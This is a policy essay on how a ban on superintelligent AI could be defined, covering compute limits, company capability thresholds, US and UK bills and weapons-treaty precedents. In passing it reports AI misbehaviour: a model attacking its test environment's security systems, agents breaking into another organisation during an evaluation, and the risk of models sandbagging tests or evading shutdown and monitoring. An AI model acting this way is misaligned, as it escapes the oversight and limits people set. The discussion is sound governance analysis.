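| IDAIS | able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | able to carry out attacks alone that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | substantially increases anyone's ability to design them |
| Global Call (examples) | development or deployment of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation | uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | deployment of systems that facilitate their development |
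| OpenAI, Critical level | fully automated AI research; no threshold for self-copying | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | enables an expert to create a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish unaided |

Differences in wording lead to different bans even on the same topic. A model that could empty the accounts of thousands of poorly protected small businesses would cross the IDAIS line on cyberattacks, but it might fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns hardened targets. The Global Call's example prohibits only "uncontrolled" release, so a developer could build the same model and offer it to selected customers.

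The IDAIS line on weapons has no baseline for judging whether an AI "substantially" increases someone's ability. That depends on what other help is available, which improves every year. If each new model were compared with the previous one, small increases could add up to a large one without any model crossing the line. OpenAI deals with this at its High level by measuring the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. A treaty would need a similarly fixed baseline.

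Self-copying comes first on the IDAIS list, but OpenAI has set no threshold for it. The company classes autonomous replication as a research subject because it considers its account of how the danger would arise too immature for formal tracking. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has three tiers for loss of control. The top tier covers models that outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. This is close to a description of superintelligence, but OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

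A measurable definition can still be unsuitable for a ban, as OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement shows. The company gives two signs that a model has reached this threshold. The first is that the model works as a superhuman research scientist. The second is that a generation's worth of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and this pace lasts for several months. The second sign is easier to measure, but a ban that relied on it would take effect only after several generations of accelerated progress.

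It has been easier to agree on topics than on thresholds. The organisers of the Global Call say that the same six areas of risk came up at each of their workshops. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas from one such meeting, including human rights and control of critical infrastructure, and notes that there was no full consensus on the specific red lines. Many of these topics have little to do with superintelligence. A ban could prohibit AI-generated child abuse material and autonomous weapons without doing anything to prevent superintelligence.

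### Abilities, actions and uses

The World Economic Forum (2025) observes that red lines can restrict both what people do with AI and what AI systems do on their own. The Global Call separates these into "uses" and "behaviours", but defines behaviours as what systems can do. This definition conflates ability with action, which a treaty has to keep separate because a system may have an ability and never act on it.

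The IDAIS statement also mixes bans on abilities with bans on conduct. It says that no system should "be able to" copy itself or carry out certain cyberattacks, which would forbid the ability, but that no system should "take actions" to increase its power unduly, which forbids only the conduct. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the whole statement as a call to prohibit developing systems that can do these things. For power seeking, that reading is much broader than the original, because any capable planner could in principle seek power.

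OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulation, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra was the better hacker. A ban based on hacking ability would therefore restrict Astra more, while a ban based on conduct would, on these results, catch only Sol. Astra could behave worse than Sol in a different simulation, which is a reason to be wary of relying on conduct.

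Forbidding a use leaves the system legal. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, which didn't require restricting any model. The EU AI Act likewise forbids companies from selling or using AI for certain manipulative purposes, but the lawyer's post points out that they may still build such systems internally. Such rules work when the danger comes from a person whom the authorities can deter. They don't address the fear behind a superintelligence ban, which is that a system could escape human control without anyone choosing to misuse it.

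The argument against forbidding abilities is that they often have good uses too. A hospital can find flaws in its software with the same skill an attacker would use. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders, which a ban on those abilities would prevent. Supporters of a superintelligence ban could preserve more of these uses by leaving most hacking and biology abilities to ordinary regulation and forbidding only those more closely tied to loss of control, such as automated AI research and evading human oversight.

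### How company thresholds differ from a ban

A model that reaches the High level under OpenAI's framework needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The framework's closest equivalent to a prohibition is its instruction to "halt further development" when a model reaches Critical. The Global Call quotes this as a sign that companies have begun to put red lines into practice. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the company can resume development without giving up the dangerous capability.

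Turning such a threshold into a ban would replace the duty to add safeguards with a duty not to build or keep the model, so better safeguards would no longer make the model legal. A treaty would also need an authority that the developer could not overrule. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The treaty's rules would have to cover government laboratories as well as companies.

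The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change to its safeguards and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This provision may be reasonable for a company facing competitors, but in a ban it would let developers use one violation to justify another, so drafters would have to replace it with some other response to cheating.

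The level of the threshold might also have to change. OpenAI defines Critical as an ability that creates a new type of threat, so that safeguards can be ready when a model reaches it. A ban meant to prevent that ability from existing has to set its limit earlier. High is the obvious candidate, but its wording would need revision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also warns that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work.

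### Two declarations in 2026

OpenAI was the first to test its Critical level in practice. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, as its governance framework also describes.

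OpenAI responded with a partial pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI linked the slowdown both to the evidence on Astra and to the earlier break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28. Smaller-scale training continued, as did some work on Astra under stricter security.

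On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in a browser component. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during this second test. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective isolation and gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

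This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it is not conclusive enough for a treaty. One of OpenAI's two alternative conditions requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", but the published examples concern only browsers and one operating system. The other condition requires novel attack strategies from start to finish, and deciding whether a strategy is novel enough takes judgment. OpenAI decided on the evidence as a whole, which suits a company erring on the side of caution, but a government told to delete its best model would dispute the wording of the conditions.

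In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient to release the model, which was at the highest level of danger in the framework. The announcement came less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's decision is consistent with a policy of managing risk, but a ban would have ended the model's development after the September finding.

Anthropic's declaration depended on the difference between known and novel weapons. In 2026 the company found that its threshold CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, had been reached, but that CB-2, for novel ones, had not. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A ban would have forbidden that model if set at CB-1 but not if set at CB-2. The choice of threshold is at least as important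 as the quality of the tests.

### Finding the forbidden model after it exists

A test can show that a model has a forbidden ability only after someone has built the model. In OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, for example, the evaluations that raised the alarm examined a model that already existed. Once a model exists, a thief could copy its parameters, and deleting them would not erase the developer's knowledge of how to recreate them. The test itself can also be dangerous. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents compromised another organisation's systems while taking a hacking evaluation.

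Supporters of capability limits reply that models can be tested before they are finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews between training, internal use and public release. An outside authority could use the same stages as checkpoints and refuse permission to continue if a partly trained model came too close to the limit.

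A lower threshold gives more warning. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, about seven months before it named Astra as Critical. A ban set at High would have stopped development at that point. It would also have outlawed the February model and every more capable successor, including many that people used without causing serious harm.

The reply depends on abilities improving gradually. If they do, regular tests with a wide margin should catch a model before it becomes uncontrollable. The plan would fail if abilities jumped suddenly between tests or if a model deliberately underperformed. (A later section discusses whether test results can be trusted.) Automated AI research makes the problem worse, because it could shorten the time between a warning and the next generation of models from months to weeks. The margin for AI research ability would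 have to be wide enough to stop models that still seem far from dangerous.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a plan by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Developers could use scaling laws to estimate a model's perplexity before training starts, so they could partly predict whether it would exceed the limits.

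OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. The second problem is more serious, because a model could gain forbidden abilities through reasoning while its perplexity stayed the same. On its own, a perplexity limit would work much like a limit on pre-training compute, giving early warning but missing what developers do after pre-training.

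## Forbidding superintelligence by definition

A ban can also describe superintelligence directly, for example by forbidding anyone to develop "AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field", without mentioning computing operations or test scores. In September 2026, two American legislators put a definition of this kind into a bill that carries prison sentences.

### The case for naming the goal

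A definition of superintelligence states what the ban is meant to prevent. The American law on digital audio tape failed because it described a machine, although Congress was worried about copying. A ban that describes superintelligence itself would still apply if someone built it on a new kind of chip or with a training method the drafters had not imagined.

A definition of superintelligence that covers whole systems would also be harder to evade than a compute limit. Developers can use distillation to keep a model below the limit, or they could run thousands of legal models as a team that achieves far more than any one model could. Neither method would avoid a ban based on this definition, because only the abilities of the resulting system would matter.

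A ban that targets superintelligence by definition would leave most other AI legal. Even a very large weather-forecasting model would be allowed, because it is outstanding in only one field. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and one of the American bill's two sponsors, stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

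People without technical knowledge can also understand and support such a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. A petition for a limit of 10^24 FLOP would probably not have attracted all of them. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's demand.

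Some of that breadth comes from vagueness, because people can sign the same sentence while picturing different systems. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) repeats poll figures cited by Sanders that 91% of Americans think AI needs safeguards and 73% fear it could threaten human survival. Those answers concern AI in general, so they don't show which systems people would want a ban to cover.

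### Comparison with people, power over people, and structure

Most definitions of superintelligence compare AI with people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and Scher and colleagues describe AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

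A definition that compares AI with humans needs to specify which humans. By the early 1980s, chess programs could beat most casual players, but none won a match against the reigning world champion until 1997. A definition that refers only to "human" performance could take effect years earlier or later, depending on whether a court compares the system with an average adult, a specialist or the best person alive. The *Statement* uses "all humans", so the comparison is with the best person.

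Defining superintelligence as better than humans at *all* cognitive tasks creates a loophole. A developer could build a system that outperforms every scientist, engineer and military planner, but deliberately leave it unable to interpret music so that it falls outside the definition. Scher and colleagues can safely use "all" because their agreement relies on compute limits, but developers could exploit the word in a ban that depended on the definition. Bostrom's "virtually all" is safer, although someone would have to decide how many gaps it allows.

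A definition can instead refer to what a system could do to people, such as destroy or disempower humanity. This describes the fear behind the ban and needs no list of fields. A system skilled at designing viruses and avoiding detection could qualify even if it wrote poor legal briefs. But a system's power also depends on its surroundings. A model that could shut down most of the world's electricity in 2027 might be unable to do so in 2030 if utilities had strengthened their networks, and it would then become legal even though the model itself hadn't changed.

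Aguirre, whose compute cap appeared earlier, defines dangerous AI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Software that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but narrow, and it is not autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one job. A chatbot that only answers questions can be general without being very autonomous. Aguirre worries most about systems that are strong in all three, since they could pursue goals in any field without human help. He would license such systems rather than forbid them, but drafters could use the same combination to define what a ban forbids.

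The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, already uses a combination of this kind. It defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. AI that someone could easily modify to have all three characteristics also qualifies.

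Requiring a combination of properties leaves more harmless AI legal, but it also makes the ban easier for developers to avoid, since removing any one property makes a system legal. Aguirre sees this as partly an advantage, because he wants companies to build powerful tools that leave decisions to people. But a user can often restore the missing property. Scaffolding software can turn a model that answers questions into an agent that carries out long projects, which is why the words "easily be modified" are so important in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

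That bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose staff would advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence, with nationalisation among the options. It would not forbid superintelligence, so no company would break the law by building a system that met the definition, and the loose wording could do little damage. It would need to be much more exact if someone could go to prison for misreading it.

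### Putting a number on human level

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors, tries to make the comparison with people measurable. It uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides cognition into ten abilities, following a psychological theory that underlies many intelligence tests. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, long-term memory storage and speed, and each counts for up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage.

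Legislators could write a score on this scale into a law, and two testers would probably agree on a model's score more often than two judges would agree on the meaning of "human cognitive performance". But very different models can get the same total. A model with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory scores 90%, as does a model that scores 90% on each of the ten. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that matches one in everything and a model that is far more capable would both score 100%. Legislators could therefore use the scale to identify AGI but not superintelligence.

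*Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, extends its scale further. An "expert" system performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults, while a superintelligence outperforms everyone across a wide range of tasks. The percentiles specify which people to compare the system with, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

Percentiles also suggest that the gap between human-level and superhuman AI may be narrow. No person is at the 90th percentile in medicine, law, physics, programming and music at once. A system that equalled a good specialist in each field would have a broader range than any individual, and its owner could run thousands of copies. Human-level AI in every field and superintelligence may therefore arrive almost together, which would make it hard for a legislator to allow the first and forbid the second.

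### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced their bill on September 3, 2026. They had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, restrict its precursors and temporarily pause the training of large models.

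The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence as the bill developed. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow human governments or had dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave a more formal definition with two alternatives, one based on comparison with people and the other on power over them. The sponsors changed both alternatives in their September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

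| Text | Level compared with people | Breadth | Other route to qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | greatly exceeds | virtually all domains of interest | none |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | significantly outperforms all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | none |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | matches or exceeds, with autonomy and potential self-modification also required | most domains or tasks | none |
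| Sanders and Casar, summary | matches or exceeds | a broad range of domains or tasks | able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
| Sanders and Casar, release in the Orlando Advocate | exceeds | most domains | able to destroy or disempower humanity |

The comparison in the summary follows the Hawley–Blumenthal bill almost word for word, including the phrase about easy modification. But the earlier bill's definition also requires autonomy and self-modification, while Sanders and Casar require only broad ability.

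The word "match" in the summary's definition extends the ban to AI that is only as good as people. S. 2604, a Senate bill on congress.wiki, uses nearly the same test to define artificial *general* intelligence, as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. A company that reached AGI would therefore break a law against superintelligence that used the summary's wording. A definition that uses "exceeds" sets a higher threshold, but without Bostrom's "greatly", it would still cover AI that is only slightly better than people.

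Changing "a broad range" to "most" also narrows the ban, but how much depends on how officials divide human thought into fields. Suppose they list 40 fields and a model outperforms people in 15 of them, which is arguably a broad range but not most. If officials then split six of the model's strong fields, such as mathematics and programming, into five parts each, the list has 64 fields and the model leads in 39. It now outperforms people in most fields, although its abilities haven't changed. Drafters who choose "most" would therefore need to attach the list of fields to the ban.

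"Can easily be modified to exhibit" covers a model that lacks some ability only because its developer hasn't added it yet. Without this phrase, a company could stop when its model was one short fine-tuning run away from being prohibited, and wait. But the phrase also means that a model can become illegal because of someone else's discovery. A developer might publish a legal model in March, and an unrelated researcher might find an easy way to make it far more capable in September. The bill would need to specify whether the developer must withdraw the model, which may be impossible once people have downloaded it. The September 23 release omits the phrase.

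The alternative based on power also changed. The summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one way of disempowering humanity, while the later release mentions only overthrowing it. The later wording covers fewer systems, because a system that writes effective propaganda could undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it. A treaty would also have to drop the reference to one country, since no other state would join a ban that protected only the U.S. government.

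The later release also adds "destroy" and drops "plan and execute". This wording seems to more easily cover a system that designs a deadly virus but leaves the rest to a terrorist, because such a system may have the capability to destroy humanity without executing the plan itself. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, combines the two versions and describes AI able "to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The Standard's account of the House bill refers to AI that surpasses humans across most fields, which suggests the sponsors introduced the narrower version of the comparison.

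The bill also restricts systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar particularly emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced AI without human input.

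These traits could forbid more AI than the definition of superintelligence does. Taken literally, the capacity to deceive humans includes a program's ability to bluff at poker. The bill would need to limit that trait to something like deceiving the people responsible for overseeing the system, as the scientists' red lines agreed in Beijing do. Self-modification is similarly broad, because many ordinary programs adjust their own settings as they receive new data.

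### The pause, the penalties and the bill's prospects

The temporary pause in the House bill uses a compute threshold. According to The Standard, it covers systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the number every year. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the pause by training with whole-number arithmetic. The European Union uses the same figure.

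During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. If the pause had no exception for repairs, it could stop a developer from retraining an existing model to fix a dangerous flaw. The bill would have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the pause would start before the department could do this.

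The permanent ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). HK01 also lists owning and funding it, which would extend the ban to investors. The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

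Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who were not decision-makers could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its assets and intellectual property or receive what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forced dissolution, cancellation of the company's charter and a permanent end to its business.

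Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

By December 2026, neither chamber had passed the bill. It had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends in January. HK01 reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House backers, urged them to make the pause and the ban a priority from the first day. Sanders said he would revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

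The bill is still unlikely to become law. Trump promised at the United Nations to "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reports, and he has told his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but a president who opposed that aim would run the negotiations.

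### Applying the definition before the harm

A ban that defines AGI by the catastrophe it could cause seems to leave courts unable to act until the catastrophe happens. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes this objection to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. It predicts that such a ban would be enforced through civil fines after the event, as under the EU AI Act.

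The Sanders–Casar bill partly answers the objection. It forbids systems that have the *capability* to disempower humanity, so prosecutors would not need to wait for a system to use it. The bill also has criminal penalties and requires official approval before release. However, the capability would still be difficult to prove, because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer the capability from simulations and narrower tests, then decide which results were sufficient, as drafters of a capability test do in advance.

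The law of attempts offers a better reply. Police can arrest someone for trying to build a bomb that would never have worked, because the offence depends on what the person intended and whether they took serious steps towards it. Sanders and Casar would likewise punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. A company that raised money to build superintelligence, hired staff and started training could be breaking the law long before it succeeded.

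This makes a definition in words much more useful than the objection implies. Several leading companies have publicly said they want to build superintelligence, and such a ban could end those projects without anyone having to measure their models. But companies can stop saying so. After a few prosecutions, they might continue the same research and call it work on a scientific assistant, and prosecutors would need internal documents or witnesses to prove the real aim. An attempt also generally requires intent, so a company that accidentally built superintelligence while trying to make a better chatbot would not have attempted to build it.

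### General AI that is not superintelligent

Critics may also object that a ban on superintelligence would in practice forbid general AI. Computers have exceeded people at certain specialised tasks for decades, as TechRadar points out, and regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable. Under the wording "match or exceed" and "a broad range", they might have to forbid a useful assistant that was as good as an average office worker at writing, translation, arithmetic and planning, although the sponsors plainly had something more powerful in mind.

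Courts can sometimes correct for such wording. Carol Anne Bond spread irritating chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon so broadly that prosecutors charged Bond under it. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused to apply the law to her, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she did chemical warfare. A judge might similarly refuse to treat an office assistant as a superintelligence, even if the definition's wording about a broad range of tasks covered it.

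Drafters shouldn't rely on this. The Court's decision also depended on the division of power between the federal government and the states, which would matter much less for a national AI law. Courts in other countries might follow the literal definition, and Chinese and American courts could narrow the same treaty in different ways.

Some supporters would reply that the ban *should* cover human-level general AI. If a system that matches specialists in every field can run as thousands of copies and automate AI research, waiting for it to "greatly exceed" people could be too late. This argument is serious and fits MIRI's aim of stopping before AI can automate its own development. But covering human-level AI would sacrifice two of the main advantages of banning only superintelligence. The ban would no longer leave most other AI alone, and its supporters could not assume that everyone who opposes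 superintelligence also opposes AGI. Legislators who want the earlier boundary would do better to state it openly than to rely on the word "match" to set it.

### Fair notice

People must be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. In the United States, a court can strike down a criminal statute if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926. A developer facing 20 years in prison could argue that even experts disagree about what superintelligence is.

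Yet courts apply many imprecise prohibitions. American antitrust law makes it a crime to restrain trade unreasonably. In 1913 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that the law was too vague. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that people's fates often depend on whether they judge a matter of degree the same way a jury later does.

Drug law is a closer comparison, because it also has to cover things nobody has made yet. Chemists used to avoid bans by slightly altering a listed drug. In 1986 Congress responded by extending the ban to substances intended for human consumption that were "substantially similar" to certain listed drugs in structure and in actual or intended effect. Courts have generally upheld this wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was illegal or what features made it so, and noted that this requirement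 reduces concerns about vagueness.

The AI bill's recklessness requirement would help in a similar way. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. An engineer who did not know that a system might qualify would not go to prison, but an executive who read repeated internal warnings and carried on might. Companies could also submit their plans to the new department before training and find out whether the law would allow them. American courts are more tolerant of a vague business regulation when companies can ask an agency to clarify it.

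This conflicts with the strict liability that *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* recommends, but the post pairs it with exact thresholds. Someone who exceeds 10^24 FLOP can fairly be punished without proof of intent, because anyone can look up the limit beforehand. Strict liability for building something that "exceeds human cognitive performance" would punish people for guessing wrong. A ban with a definition in words must therefore require proof of knowledge or recklessness, even though a few careless developers will escape prison as a result. The authorities could still shut down the system, since that does not require anyone to be guilty.

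The alternative definition, based on power, is harder to defend. Also in 2015, the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that applied to crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Court objected that judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it would be. It did not object to juries judging the risk of what a defendant actually did. A jury deciding whether a system could disempower humanity would also have to imagine events that had not happened, although it would have a real system to consider. Comparing a system's work with that of human specialists is a more familiar task, and a prosecutor would probably prefer to rely on it.

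A treaty would leave these problems to national law, because each member would write its own criminal offence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 works this way, and its central prohibition is as open-ended as a definition of superintelligence. It covers biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, whatever their origin or method of production. That wording applied to genetically engineered germs without amendment. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining it.

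## Forbidding the goal in words and its precursors by measurement

The Biological Weapons Convention has an open-ended prohibition that new methods have not outdated, but it gave other states no measurable limit to check. Inspectors can check a compute threshold, but it may no longer match the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Some drafters therefore want to state the goal of the ban in words, so that it covers new methods, and enforce it through things that people can measure before a superintelligence exists.

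Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, set out this two-part plan in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He wanted a law banning the pursuit of superintelligence and a regulator that monitored developers to enforce it. Such a law is attractive because it could combine the strengths of compute thresholds, capability tests and definitions of superintelligence.

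### The precedent of the Chemical Weapons Convention

States have already built one ban this way, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A tonne of poison can therefore be legal in a pesticide factory but illegal in an artillery depot. Lawyers call this purpose test the general purpose criterion.

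The Convention adds three lists, called schedules, to guide its inspectors. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas, and no member may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but chemists can turn into mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a choking gas from the First World War that factories now use in bulk to make plastics. A government has to declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. Inspectors use the declaration only to decide where to look, and the phosgene stays legal as long as it is meant for a legal purpose.

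The criterion has covered chemicals that were not on the lists. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on any schedule. The attack still broke the Convention, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. The members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year. Chlorine has never been on the schedules, because waterworks everywhere need it, but the Convention's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used it as a chemical weapon in Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

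Douma also shows the arrangement's limits. The criterion made the attack illegal, but inspectors following the schedules had no reason to count Syria's chlorine beforehand. The criterion can also cover too much, as it did when American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the law implementing the Convention.

An AI ban could not copy the Convention exactly. The schedules draw on experience, because chemists know which substances kill and what goes into them, whereas a list of steps towards superintelligence would be mostly guesses. The criterion also exempts people whose purpose is peaceful. Supporters of an AI ban fear a system that escapes control whatever its developers intended, so their ban has to forbid the system itself, even if it is built for a peaceful purpose.

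### The UK bill's definition

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill contains no FLOP figure, although ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had built his 2023 treaty proposal around a compute cap.

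ControlAI's May 2026 draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. The bill counts the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police as authorities.

This wording avoids any comparison with human intelligence, so a court would not have to decide which humans to compare the system with. But it is unclear whether a system must be able to defeat one of the four authorities or all of them. If defeating one is enough, a hacking system that shut down hospitals while evading the police might qualify, even though it could never overpower an army.

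The bill's definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own, so it could cover a powerful tool that hostile spies control completely. By contrast, Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that no human can control.

An earlier proposal used a narrower definition. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* recounts that in March 2026, Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Read literally, this definition covers only systems that can do all three, and at least the first autonomously.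 The later bill doesn't require autonomy or international instability. Its list of authorities gives a court something more definite to consider, but the bill covers more systems than the amendment, even though its penalties include prison and the amendment only allowed an emergency shutdown.

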